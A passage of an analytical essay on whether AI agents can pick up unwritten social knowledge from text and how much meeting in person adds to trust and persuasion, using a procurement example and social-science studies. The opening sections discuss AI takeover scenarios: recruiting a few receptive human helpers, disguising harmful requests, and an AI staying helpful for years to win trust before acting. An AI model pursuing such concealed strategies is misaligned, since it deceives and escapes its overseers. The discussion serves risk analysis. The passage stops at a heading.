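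Lee and Karnofsky disagree less about the planet analogy than they appear to. Lee objected that governments would notice deliveries to a secret arms factory, and people on another planet would have the same problem. The analogy makes it plausible that an AI population could earn money, find allies and do research, but it gives less reason to think the AIs could get heavy equipment built where satellites can see it. Karnofsky answers that companies may by then have put AIs in charge of many robots and weapons, in which case the AIs wouldn't be starting from text alone.

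A large population also helps with some tasks more than others, as Karnofsky himself pointed out to 80,000 Hours. A million more scientists would greatly speed up progress in a field, but a million more experts would add little to an attempt to persuade people. Political campaigns spend heavily on changing votes and barely change them. He added that studies finding large effects from persuasion tend to cover subjects people haven't thought about, and to measure what people say afterwards instead of what they do.

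But extra copies of the AI are more useful for finding people who need little persuading than for changing a given person's mind. By emailing a thousand workshops, they may find the one with idle machines and a large loan to repay, even though the emails won't make a reluctant owner any keener.

### A few willing people

If an AI's success depends on finding receptive people, the average person's distrust of it is weak evidence that it will fail, because it can ignore the average person. This argument is strongest if the AI needs only a couple of laboratory assistants, as Yudkowsky and Soares imagine. How quickly its overall chance of success grows with repeated attempts depends on how often an attempt succeeds and how much a failed one sets the AI back.

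An AI that openly asks a thousand people to help with something terrible may find two volunteers, but it also reveals its plan to the other 998. It can reduce the risk of exposure by making the request sound harmless, but only if the job itself looks innocent. It can also approach only people who already seem sympathetic, but that leaves fewer candidates, and few people can get into a suitable laboratory to begin with.

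Yudkowsky and Soares's example of imprisoned crime bosses shows another limit. Most of the bosses had built their empires before they went to prison, and their men knew what happened to people who disobeyed. In prison they lost their physical presence but kept their history and reputation. A new AI would have neither, so it would have to recruit people as an unknown prisoner would.

Karnofsky has also described a route that needs no recruitment. He told 80,000 Hours that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing wrong and wait. If it is helpful and honest for long enough, people will give it more and more to run, until it writes everyone's code and everyone trusts it. The AI makes friends and acquires a position by being good at its job. A company that lets an agent buy its housings this year may let it choose all the suppliers next year. The limits view describes an AI that starts as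 a stranger, so it barely applies to one that has worked at the company for a decade.

### Where the two views part

Lee accepts that an AI could trick people and hire some of them remotely, and Karnofsky accepts that persuading strangers is hard. Four questions remain in dispute.

1. Can an AI learn tacit social knowledge from text? The workaround view needs the written record to contain enough of it to tell a final "no" from an opening bid. The limits view needs an important part to be missing, and missing in a way that more examples wouldn't fix.

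2. How much does presence add? If meeting the workshop owner makes a yes slightly more likely, an agent can make up the difference by writing to more workshops. If people only take serious risks for someone they have met, more emails won't help a hostile AI, although an agent buying metal boxes would hardly notice.

3. Can an AI borrow a role, and on what terms? Both sides agree that a person can sign a lease or chair a meeting on its behalf. They differ on how often that person would ask what it was for, and whether the AI could carry on if they refused.

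4. How much human help does a catastrophe need? Yudkowsky and Soares think it might be two people for a short time, while Lee has in mind a workforce that governments would notice. This depends mostly on engineering and biology, but it affects how much the other three questions matter. With only two helpers to find, an AI could be bad at reading people, never meet anyone, hold no position and still succeed. With a hundred thousand, it could be the most charming correspondent in history and still have to explain the factory.

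## Can unwritten social knowledge be learned from text?

An agent can learn from text only what has left some trace there, and some kinds of tacit knowledge leave far more traces than others. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) sorts tacit knowledge by the reason it stays unwritten into three kinds, which he calls relational, somatic and collective.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could put into words but haven't, often because nobody has asked and sometimes, as the business website Commoncog notes, because they would rather not tell. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) gives the example of an early high-voltage laser. Scientists who built one from a circuit diagram naturally put its heavy capacitor, about the size of a car battery, on the bench, and the laser didn't work. Those who had spent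 time with a group that owned a working laser copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame above the electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which the laser needed to work. People could copy the habit without knowing the reason, and the explanation reached the written record only later.

In the housings order, relational knowledge includes who at the workshop can approve a discount, and the fact that the firm that does its painting is always late. Either fact would fit in one line of an email.

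Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people can't put into words, such as balancing on a bicycle. A machinist, for example, may feel that a sheet is about to crack. The agent will never have this skill, but neither do most human buyers, who pay a workshop that does. It matters more to people who have to make difficult things themselves, such as those in a chip factory.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living there. Taber (2013) explains in *Personal or Collective Knowledge*, a review of the book, that Collins regards individuals as parasites on this shared knowledge. Balancing on a bicycle takes somatic knowledge, but riding one through traffic also takes collective knowledge, because the courtesies of the road belong to the community of road users. An agent buying housings needs collective knowledge to judge whether "we can't do that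 price" is final, how soon a second reminder becomes rude, and how firmly it can complain about misplaced holes without losing the owner's goodwill. The Persian custom of taarof is also collective knowledge.

### Passing as a physicist

By the late 1990s Collins could hold his own in technical arguments with gravitational-wave physicists, who look for tiny ripples in space, although he couldn't do their calculations or help build their detectors. He called this ability interactional expertise, meaning fluency in a field's language gained by talking with its practitioners, without practising it oneself. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that it can be as good as a practitioner's understanding for making technical judgements. Managers of technical projects rely on it, as do sports coaches who never played. A good buyer of metal parts may never have bent a sheet of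 steel, but can tell when a drawing specifies a part that will crack.

Collins and Evans also make a stronger claim, which they call a bold conjecture. They suggest that someone who has only talked about a field can in principle become as fluent as someone who works in it, so that no test using language alone could tell them apart.

They test such claims with the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test for machines. A judge puts written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to a group and one who is pretending to. In the first gravitational-wave version, reported in 2006, a physicist set seven questions. Another physicist answered them, and so did Collins, who was pretending to be one. Nine more physicists read the answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that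 seven couldn't tell which was which and two picked Collins as the real physicist.

The rules helped him. Collins and Evans acknowledge that the game banned mathematical and personal questions, that somebody removed obvious signs of style from the answers, and that the judges had to concentrate on substance. A question about his doctoral supervisor might have given him away.

Collins played again in 2015, after several years of attending only about one meeting a year. Nine people answered eight questions: Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Markers gave each answer between one and four points, for a maximum of 32. Four other gravitational-wave physicists gave their colleagues an average of 27, Collins 25, the astronomers and astrophysicists 19, and the social scientists 17.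 So Collins, a sociologist who had spent years talking to the specialists, scored higher than professional scientists from their own department. Two social scientists with no knowledge of the field also marked the answers, but they couldn't tell the experts from the rest and gave every group between 17 and 20.

One unusually persistent sociologist is a small sample, and the experiments with other groups are better evidence because they compare people with different amounts of exposure. In one, described in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), judges tried to tell a colour-blind person from someone with normal vision only by talking to them about colour. Colour-blind people have heard others discuss colour all their lives. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that people well socialised in a group's language were indistinguishable from full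 members, while those without that background could be identified.

Collins and Evans then chose blindness as a hard case, hoping to find where their conjecture failed, and were surprised when it didn't fail there. Blind people pretending to be sighted did much better than sighted people pretending to be blind. Blind people live among sighted people and hear them talk, whereas most sighted people spend little time with blind people. The gap is hard to explain by intelligence or acting ability.

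These results support the workaround view on the question of bodies, but they don't show that text is enough. Collins learned his physics in conversation over coffee, lunch and dinner, and his knowledge went out of date when he stopped turning up. In the 2015 game, he was sure that the physicists had wrongly answered a question about why anyone would build a detector underground. He thought the main reason was to escape changes in air density. That had been right a decade earlier, but he had missed the field's later conclusion that tiny ripples in the ground were the serious problem.

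When detectors picked up the first gravitational wave in September 2015, the sociologist Harry Collins saved 104 emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, of whom he knew roughly 20. A few years earlier he would have known about 40. He could follow the technical content, but often couldn't tell how seriously to take it because he no longer knew many of the senders. When he remarked to one scientist that an argument seemed very weird, the scientist replied that it was perhaps less weird considering who had made it. Collins concluded that "the written word is not just written." An AI agent has the same difficulty judging how seriously to take a sales manager's "no problem at all".

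### Madeleine and the talking lion

Hubert Dreyfus, who also traced trust back to the body, argued from 1967 onward that computers would need bodies to be intelligent. According to *Interactional Imogen* (Collins, 2020), he held that nobody can understand a practice without having mastered it. This implies that no sports coach could be any good without having played at the highest level.

The AI pioneer Doug Lenat answered Dreyfus with the case of Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She was blind and severely disabled from birth and couldn't carry out simple physical tasks, but she had learned to speak fluently by talking with the people who cared for her. Lenat reasoned that if she could learn language with so little use of her body, a computer might learn it without a body.

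Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger replied that Madeleine did have a body, with a front and a back, and could feel gravity and movement. In *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), Collins argued that Dreyfus was confusing the individual with the group. He said a society of lions would have no word for chairs, because lions' knees don't bend the right way for sitting on them. But a lion cub with a gift for speech, brought up among people, could learn to talk about chairs without ever sitting on one. On this view, a language needs a community with bodies, but an individual can learn it from that community without sharing all its physical experiences.

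By 2020 Collins had partly changed his mind. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes, where they hear as much talk as a baby does, and none has learned to speak. Madeleine's brain had evolved in a species with human bodies, an advantage a computer doesn't start with. He still believed that if engineers built the equivalent of a human brain, immersion in talk, perhaps with some minimal set of senses, would be enough for it to acquire a human culture.

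The Madeleine case is weak evidence because it is one person's story, and Collins and Evans call Sacks an unreliable source for it because he was writing for a different purpose. The case is also less important now that language models write fluently without a body or an evolutionary history, which shows that neither is necessary for fluent writing. Dreyfus could still have denied that the models understand what they write, but the workshop's sales manager is concerned only with whether the agent's messages make sense and suit the situation.

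### Learning from the internet

When Collins sided with Lenat in the 1990s, he had another reason for thinking computers couldn't be intelligent. They couldn't be socialised, that is, absorb a community's ways by taking part in its life. Programmers wrote the rules by hand at the time, and no list of rules covers when it is all right to break one.

Language models weakened this objection because they pick up patterns from what people write. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, accepts that this is much closer to human socialisation, but argues that it leaves out the first stage. Children first learn to speak in a family, a small, trusted group that always calls a rattle a rattle. Collins speculates that this is where they get the idea of truth. They learn to read at school, and later join a trade or profession. A language model starts partway through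 the school years, with written text, and reads everything. Online, a crank and a professor can look much the same. Collins concludes that a newborn who could somehow read, and who learned about the world only from the internet, wouldn't form a stable picture of it either. Developers try to correct for this afterwards by having people rate the model's answers.

Collins's account plausibly explains why early chatbots invented things. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it listed six books, of which one didn't seem to exist and two were other people's with altered titles. His account is less convincing about manners. He says that reading everything works very well for learning fluent English, because nearly everyone who writes online is fluent. By the same reasoning, it should work for many customs. Although writers disagree widely about vaccines, for example, most of them know that sending someone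 four reminders in one morning is too many.

Collins and Thorne argue that models appear to get cleverer largely because people have written more for them to learn from. They tested this with the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle. One of three boxes holds a car and the other two hold goats. The contestant picks a box, and the host, who knows where the car is, opens another to show a goat. Switching to the remaining box raises the chance of winning the car from one third to two thirds. In April 2025 they gave 20 models a new version in which the players were the few survivors of an apocalypse. All 20 advised switching. Fourteen people also answered the new version, and the researchers discarded four of their replies, two for giving no reasons and two for disputing the solution to the original puzzle. The other ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

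Missing knowledge is an unlikely explanation for this result. Plenty of fiction describes people after a disaster who need food more than a car, and the models were presumably trained on some of it but didn't apply it here. Collins and Thorne suggest, as an alternative reading, that the familiar puzzle overwhelmed the details of the new one. An agent could make the same mistake with a supplier by answering the standard version of an email and missing an unusual phrase that changes its meaning.

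Collins and Thorne's explanation also doesn't easily account for one of their own examples. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a version of the puzzle with glass doors, through which the contestant could see the car. It later got this right, and they presume that it had absorbed online discussion of the trick or that somebody had corrected it by hand. Collins then tried a version with solid doors in which the goats had defecated on their way into the boxes. ChatGPT handled it perfectly, and Collins and Thorne admit that how it did so "remains a puzzle". They also expect later models to solve the apocalypse version once people have discussed it in print. Testing their explanation therefore requires new puzzles and current models, since the models of April 2025 are several generations old.

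They can imagine a language model joining the gravitational-wave physicists and learning from their conversation, as Collins did. They say the model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, but Collins lacked one too and still scored 25 out of 32. The larger obstacle is that nobody has included a model in those conversations.

A newer paper by Collins, Thorne and two colleagues, *More Problems of Large Language Models in Comparison with Human Knowledge* (2026), classifies 13 kinds of failure. According to Cardiff Metropolitan University's *New research identifies fundamental weaknesses in AI language models* (2026), the paper describes a "response imperative", a tendency to answer with or without a reliable basis. People learn at school when to admit that they aren't sure. In the housings order, an agent that guesses who approves discounts at the workshop, and writes to the wrong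 person, is worse off than one that knows it has to find out.

### Models against people

In the best-known recent Turing test, participants chose an AI system as the human more often than they chose the real person. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (2025) had participants exchange messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. Participants chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same instructions, 56% of the time. Without the persona, they chose GPT-4.5 about 36% of the time.

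The drop suggests that the model could already write like a particular sort of person but didn't do so unless told to. So human researchers made one of the social judgements for it, by deciding which sort of person would be believable. The test was easy in other ways too. The judges were members of the public and students, who may have been as easy to fool about whether someone belonged to a trade as the outsiders who marked Collins's physics. Nobody with 20 years in sheet metal questioned the model about the trade. Five minutes is also too short to find out whether someone remembers a promise.

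A bot can escape detection without fitting in. *Machine Impostors Can Avoid Human Detection* (Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2023) tested bots in a much simpler kind of Turing test. The bots could avoid detection by imitating past interactions, but they interrupted the formation of stable conventions. A buyer and a supplier also develop conventions, such as what "urgent" means between them, and someone else's correspondence won't contain these.

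Other tests measure social knowledge directly. *AI models exceed individual human accuracy in predicting everyday social norms* (Pontus Strimling and colleagues, 2025) compared how closely models and individual people matched the average human judgement of what is appropriate in 555 everyday scenarios. GPT-4.5 came closer than every human participant. In a second study, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7% of people and GPT-5 beat 97.8%. This is strong evidence that written text contains a great deal of collective tacit knowledge, and that models can extract it without living in a society.

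But the comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they are. A person may be far from the average because of unusual opinions, while still knowing what other people think. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so an agent that asks a second model to check its manners may get the same wrong answer. And a model can score well overall but still handle a particular custom badly, as the older models did with taarof.

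In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five standard emotional intelligence tests, some of which include conflicts at work. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for people in the studies that first established the tests. But the tests don't measure whether a model can pick out the relevant facts, because the question writer has already chosen them, put them into a short paragraph and usually listed the possible responses. At the workshop, the agent has to notice for itself that the sales manager, who used to answer within the hour, has taken three days over a simple question.

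All these models are older than the ones an agent would run on now, and newer models will probably score higher on the same kind of tests. But we wouldn't learn much from that about the part of the job the tests don't cover.

### Who decides at this workshop

Text records a lot of social knowledge indirectly. A model can learn how soon a reminder becomes rude from many messages and the reactions to them, even if no manual states it. It can learn other knowledge that a whole society or trade shares in the same way. But it can't learn the name of the person who approves discounts at one workshop with 30 employees if nobody has ever written it down. More training data of the usual kind won't help, and more intelligence would allow at most a good guess that it is the owner.

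The agent can ask about what it doesn't know, though. A buyer can ordinarily ask, "Does anyone else need to approve a change to the price?", and the sales manager can answer in a sentence. Asking can even replace some of the tacit skill. An agent that can't tell whether a "no" is final may write, "Would the price change if we ordered 3,000?" This may make it look a little eager, but the reply will usually show whether the price is still negotiable.

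The agent can also learn from how people respond. If a sales manager answers questions about materials in ten minutes but always takes until the next morning to answer questions about money, someone else probably decides about money. A human buyer who works by email learns about a supplier in much the same way, but an agent can keep every message and compare them all, which few human buyers would bother to do.

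Asking fails when neither side knows which details matter. The scientists with the useless lasers could have written to the group that had a working one, but they didn't know that the length of a lead mattered, and the owners of the working laser may not have known either. A visitor would have seen where the capacitor was. The workshop may have a similar unnoticed habit, such as always drilling from the left-hand edge, that keeps putting the mounting holes two millimetres out of place. The agent might discover the habit from a video of the work, but it will only ask for one if it suspects that the way the machinist holds the sheet matters.

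Something that shows only as silence is also hard to ask about. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper that claimed to link gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked people in the field what they made of it and found that he was the only one who had read it. Weber's credibility had sunk so low that his colleagues ignored the paper, though to an outsider it looked like a contender for a Nobel prize. Nearly 20 years later it still passed the screening software of the main physics preprint server. Similarly, a bad workshop can have an excellent website when its former customers have stopped ordering without writing about it.

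A buyer who wants to know why has to find one of those customers and get an honest answer. People are often careful about what they put in writing, especially to a stranger or about a firm that might sue. Someone who would say over lunch that the foreman drinks may write in an email that the workshop "wasn't the right fit".

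## What meeting in person adds to trust and persuasion

A customer who is frank over lunch but guarded in writing is choosing a channel to suit the message. In the 1980s the organisation researchers Richard Daft and Robert Lengel developed media richness theory around such choices. They ranked channels by how quickly each side can respond, how many cues such as tone and expression come with the words, how freely people can use everyday language, and how far they can tailor a message to one person. Face-to-face conversation ranks highest, followed by the telephone, then personal letters and memos, then impersonal documents.

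Daft and Lengel argued that rich channels, such as meetings, help most when a matter is equivocal, meaning that the people involved could reasonably interpret it in different ways. For a clear matter, a written message is more efficient, so the dimensions of 2,000 metal housings belong on a drawing. But if the mounting holes are in the wrong place and each side blames the other's drawing, Daft and Lengel would have the two sides phone or meet. Their theory is mainly about understanding and doesn't establish how much more people trust someone they have met.

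The communication researcher Joseph Walther disputed the idea that relationships need the missing cues. According to his social information processing theory, people who can't see each other express warmth or irritation through their choice of words and the timing of their replies. Readers learn less about the writer from each message than they would from a conversation, so the relationship takes longer to form, but it can become just as close. In *The Rules of Virtual Groups*, Walther and Bunz (2005) used the theory to derive six rules for groups that work together online, including starting work at once and acknowledging each other's messages.

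Walther also argued that a relationship in text can become warmer than one in person. Writers choose what to reveal and can edit it before sending. Readers fill in the rest, and those who like what they have read may imagine a better person than the writer really is.

If Walther is right, a buyer who only writes will be slow to earn trust but can still earn it.

### Asking a stranger for a favour

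*Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2016) reports the largest measured advantage of meeting in person. University students each asked ten strangers to fill in a 44-item personality questionnaire for no pay. Twenty-six students approached people around campus, and 19 emailed addresses from the university directory, using nearly the same script. On average, 7.15 out of ten strangers agreed in person. By email, the average was 0.21 out of ten, or about four of the 190 people asked. Both groups had expected roughly half to agree.

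Some of this gap has little to do with trust, because a person who never opens an email hasn't decided anything about its sender. The two groups also had different measures of success. The students on campus tallied people's responses themselves, while an emailed request counted only if the stranger completed the questionnaire online.

A second experiment addressed the problem of unopened emails by asking people who had already agreed to fill in a questionnaire for a dollar to also correct the grammar in a document for free. On average, 5.43 out of seven people agreed in person, compared with 2.43 out of seven by email. Among people who were definitely paying attention, asking in person therefore roughly doubled the rate of agreement, far less than the 34-fold difference in the first experiment.

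The second estimate is also shaky. Only 44 of the 210 people who received the email completed the paid questionnaire, and Roghanizad and Bohns simulated a full sample by drawing repeatedly from those 44. A technician also sent all the emails from an invented university address, because the university's ethics board had become concerned that students were spamming other students.

The strangers' answers suggest two reasons why asking in person works. They rated their trust in the person asking at an average of 5.66 in person and 4.37 by email, and they said that refusing someone face to face would be more uncomfortable. Some of the people who agreed on campus may therefore have done so mainly to avoid awkwardness. That is enough to get a questionnaire completed, but it probably does less to make someone keep a promise next month, when the person who asked is no longer there.

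Later experiments by Roghanizad and Bohns compared more channels. Asking in person worked best, and video and phone calls worked better than email or text messages (Catt 2021, *For best results, ask in person instead of over Zoom*). According to Toronto Metropolitan University, participants had expected little or no difference, but the differences were large. This supports Timothy B. Lee's ranking of face to face, then telephone, then text, at least for small favours from strangers.

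At the rate people agreed by email in the first experiment, getting one yes takes about 48 messages. Sending that many takes an AI agent almost no effort, but it doesn't help when only one person can give the yes, such as the planning officer for a particular site. The ethics board also became worried after fewer than 200 polite emails, although it was supervising the research and so was more likely to notice than most organisations would be.

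The strangers whom the students asked for help gained nothing by giving it, but a workshop that receives an enquiry about 2,000 housings could make money from the order. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether the workshop will answer. They are more relevant if the agent later asks the owner for a favour, such as keeping two machinists late on a Friday.

### Trust that builds over weeks

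Building trust with people you work with is different from getting them to agree to a single request. In *Effects of Four Computer-Mediated Communications Channels on Trust Development*, Bos, Olson and colleagues (2002) had groups of three talk face to face, by video, by audio or by text chat while playing a game. Everyone did well if all cooperated, but each player could gain by not cooperating. Text chat produced the least trust. Video and audio groups did nearly as well as those who met, but their cooperation took longer to develop and was more vulnerable to exploitation.

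Players who could hear but not see each other gained most of the benefit of meeting in person, which is evidence that trust doesn't require physical presence. Much of text's disadvantage in this game seems to have come from the lack of a live voice, which an AI can now provide over the telephone.

Wilson, Straus and McEvily (2006), in *All in due time*, ran a longer study, following 52 three-person teams for three weeks. The teams worked on a task in which members' interests partly agreed and partly conflicted. Some teams communicated face to face, some communicated by computer, and some switched from one to the other. Trust started lower in the online teams but rose to a level comparable with the face-to-face teams, and the teams that switched followed a similar pattern. Inflammatory remarks slowed the growth of trust online.

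This is what Walther's theory predicts. Scissors, Gill and Gergle (2008) describe other research that also found trust grew faster in person but reached similar levels in text when people had enough time. They also discuss how people may adopt each other's vocabulary as a sign of affinity, which works in writing too.

The teams in these experiments had a reason to keep talking because the researchers had given them a shared task. Someone who gets a message from a stranger may have no such reason. Text seems to be weakest at the start, when the recipient can delete the message and the slow process that Walther describes never begins. Placing an order gets an agent past this point because the sales manager then has a commercial reason to reply. By the third order, the agent and the manager may have been writing to each other for longer than Wilson and colleagues' teams did.

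Lee thinks a hostile AI would need much more from its co-conspirators than three weeks of work on an assigned task. Nobody in these teams risked prison for a colleague. The experiments make it plausible that working trust can grow through text, but they provide almost no evidence about whether text can also build loyalty that holds under serious danger.

### Video against text

Experiments with political video suggest that presence makes much less difference to opinions. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with a total of 7,609 Americans and 72 video clips, of which 48 were political advertisements and 24 were popular YouTube clips about Covid-19. For each message, the researchers randomly assigned participants to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or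 receive nothing.

People who watched the video believed more strongly than those who read the text that the event shown had really happened, by 0.26 and 0.28 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's answers normally vary. They also agreed more with the message, but only by 0.08 and 0.11 standard deviations. If we picked one viewer and one reader at random, the viewer would believe more strongly in the event about 57% or 58% of the time, and agree more strongly with the message about 52% or 53% of the time, where 50% would mean that video made no difference.

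The true advantage of video over text may be even smaller, because transcripts are unusually dull and a good article on the same subject would probably persuade more people. On the other hand, a recorded clip is a poor substitute for meeting a politician in person, because the politician in the clip can't answer an objection or notice that the viewer has stopped listening.

An agent could use the distinction between belief and agreement. If it sends the workshop a video of a ruler held against the misplaced holes, the owner will probably believe more readily that the holes are misplaced than if the agent only described them. The video will do less to convince the owner that the workshop should pay.

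Meeting in person multiplies agreement to a request but barely changes opinions, and its effect on trust fades within weeks. The effects differ because someone asked face to face has to answer at once, with the other person watching, while a viewer can change their mind about the minimum wage, or not, without anybody noticing. Trust in a colleague depends heavily on whether they do what they said they would, and a team that works online can see that as well as a team that meets.

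The experiments also compared different things: a live person with an email in the campus study, and a recording with a transcript in the study by Wittenberg and colleagues. We therefore can't tell how much of the contrast in their results comes from the kind of outcome and how much from the absence of a live person. An experiment in which people argued for the same political opinion in person, by phone and in writing would help separate the two.

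### Whether people can see a lie

Meeting in person might increase trust and persuasion because people learn something true about each other, or because it makes them more compliant whether or not they learn anything. Lie detection is a good test of the first explanation, since many people believe they can judge honesty from a face. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who tried to distinguish lies from truths without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They correctly identified 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

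Seeing the speaker didn't help much. People who watched video without sound were right 50.5% of the time, those who only heard the speaker 53%, and those who saw and heard the speaker 54%. In experiments that compared channels directly, people who read transcripts were more accurate than those who watched silent video, and their accuracy didn't differ significantly from that of people who had sound, with or without picture.

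Talking to the speaker made people more trusting. People assessing their own conversation partner judged 65% of statements true, compared with about 56% for people who watched someone else's conversation. They were no better at telling which statements were true, with 52% accuracy compared with the observers' 54%. A workshop owner who meets a new customer in person may therefore trust the customer more without being any better at judging their honesty.

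Nervousness also misleads people. In video without sound, speakers with a strong reason to want to be believed appeared honest to 47% of viewers, compared with 54% for speakers who had little at stake. An honest supplier who badly needs the order could look dishonest for that reason alone. Police officers, judges and auditors were no better than other people at judging the same statements.

*I Told You So! Verbal cue beliefs are associated with truth detection* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) also found no significant difference between channels. The researchers gave 246 people eight short accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented, as video, audio or transcript. Across the three formats, participants recognised about 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies. The researchers had expected the video group to do worst, because pictures might distract people from the words, but it did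 not do significantly worse than the others.

Most of this research involves brief encounters between strangers. Bond and DePaulo found that previous exposure to a speaker raised accuracy in detecting lies from about 52% to 56%, so familiarity seems to help a little. People in the experiments also couldn't check what they heard. A buyer who visits the workshop can catch the sales manager in a lie by looking at the metal. An agent that works through text probably loses more by being unable to inspect the metal than by never seeing the sales manager's face.

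### How much information speech carries

We can also consider what a text channel leaves out in terms of bandwidth, counted in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Five bits per syllable is like guessing which of 32 syllables comes next, and eight bits is like guessing among 256, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a press release from CNRS, the French national research organisation.

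Coupé, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency*, recorded 170 people reading 15 short texts aloud in 17 languages. From large collections of writing, they estimated how unpredictable each language's syllables are. If *x* is one syllable in a word and *y* is the next, the average information per syllable is

−Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*)

where *p*(*x*, *y*) is how often the pair occurs and *p*(*y* | *x*) is the chance of *y* once *x* has been spoken. The researchers then multiplied this by the number of syllables that people spoke per second. Languages with less information per syllable tend to have faster speakers. At five bits per syllable a speaker needs 7.8 syllables a second to convey 39 bits, and at eight bits only 4.9. Across all 17 languages, the average was 39.15 bits per second.

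This figure covers only the syllables, not tone, emphasis, facial expression or gesture. Coupé and colleagues also removed pauses longer than 150 milliseconds, so their measurement would leave out a sales manager's hesitation before agreeing to a delivery date. They recorded people reading prepared texts, which excludes the interruptions and corrections of ordinary conversation.

The figure is too high in another respect, because it accounts for only one preceding syllable. Listeners use the whole sentence and what they know about the subject to guess what is coming. *Information Theory and Language* describes an experiment by Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii in which 683 people tried to predict the next character of English texts. The results imply about 1.2 to 1.4 bits per character. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 15 characters a second, counting spaces, so the words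 carry roughly 20 bits a second on this estimate.

Text can easily match either rate, since most adults read faster than people talk. Writing is usually the slow part for a human, but an AI can produce text much faster. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) identifies this higher throughput, the rate at which a speaker or writer produces content, as a main source of AI's persuasive advantage in text. Text lacks everything that Coupé and colleagues left out of their count.

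A missing signal doesn't need many bits to be valuable. One bit would settle whether the sales manager's "no problem at all" is sincere, if the agent started out thinking sincerity and insincerity equally likely. But a judge who is right 54% of the time doesn't receive anything like a whole bit. The information in such a judgement is

1 + 0.54 log₂ 0.54 + 0.46 log₂ 0.46 ≈ 0.005 bits

or about a two-hundredth of what the agent needs. The face and voice may contain more than this, but the average person doesn't extract it. Other signals may be easier to read. A glance can show that the owner is bored or has stopped following the explanation, and lie-detection experiments don't test how well people notice that.

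### Interviews that people insist on

People can rely on an interview even when it tells them little about a candidate. In 1979 a change in the law forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 applicants it had already rejected largely because of interviewers' impressions. By the end of their training and a further year of practice, these students had done about as well as those the school had originally wanted. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013) describes this case before reporting its own tests of unstructured interviews, in which interviewers ask whatever they like.

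In the first experiment, 76 students each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and then predicted that student's average grade for a term. They also knew the student's previous average and had heard that it was the best single predictor. Most also predicted the average of a second student they didn't meet. Predictions made after an interview had a correlation of 0.31 with the real grades, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without an interview, the correlation was 0.61. Just copying down the previous average would have given 0.65.

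In one group of interviews, the interviewee secretly began to answer at random after a break halfway through. The interviewer could ask only questions with two possible answers, and the interviewee looked at the first letters of the question's last two words. If both letters came from the same half of the alphabet, the answer was yes, and otherwise it was no. "Do you go to parties?" would get a yes, and "Do you ever skip class?" a no, whatever the truth. None of these interviews broke down, and the interviewers felt they had learned as much about the person as interviewers who received honest answers.

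The evidence that interviews make predictions worse is weaker than the evidence that they don't help. The first experiment used only five interviewees, two of whom took part in two different terms. In a second experiment, where some participants only watched the interviews, interviews made almost no difference to accuracy. Predicting grades also favours paperwork more than most tasks do, because past grades predict future ones so well. A workshop may have no comparable record for a new customer. Interviews in which every candidate gets the same planned questions have done somewhat better in hiring.

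People still want to meet the person they are judging. In a third experiment, participants preferred even a random interview to none. Dana and colleagues also cite surveys in which human resources executives trusted unstructured interviews more than other methods, even those who knew that the evidence favours structured interviews.

This changes what supporters of the limits view have to prove. A signal can be necessary even if it is worthless as evidence, because the decision-maker insists on it. If a planning officer wants to meet the chief executive, an agent gains nothing by pointing out that the officer can't judge honesty from a handshake. But anyone who can send a presentable human benefits from that poor judgment, since an officer who can barely tell honest visitors from dishonest ones will accept most of both.

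How often people insist on meeting in person depends on how much business they would lose by insisting and how much they have at risk. An online parts marketplace would lose most of its business if it demanded a visit before every quotation. A small workshop about to ship 2,000 housings on 30 days' credit has more at risk and fewer customers, so its owner may well want to meet the buyer. The agent can then send somebody, pay in advance, or look for another workshop.

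## How well AI persuades people in text

A human buyer who has never met the workshop owner has to make a case in writing, just as the agent does. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with people in that position. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were writing to a human or an AI.

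Three of the experiments measured changes in opinion. Participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Half the conversations with a persuader lasted more than 14 minutes. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics, which shows how much ratings shift when nobody is trying to change them.

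The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. They were instructed to persuade with information. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

### Crowd workers, debaters and canvassers

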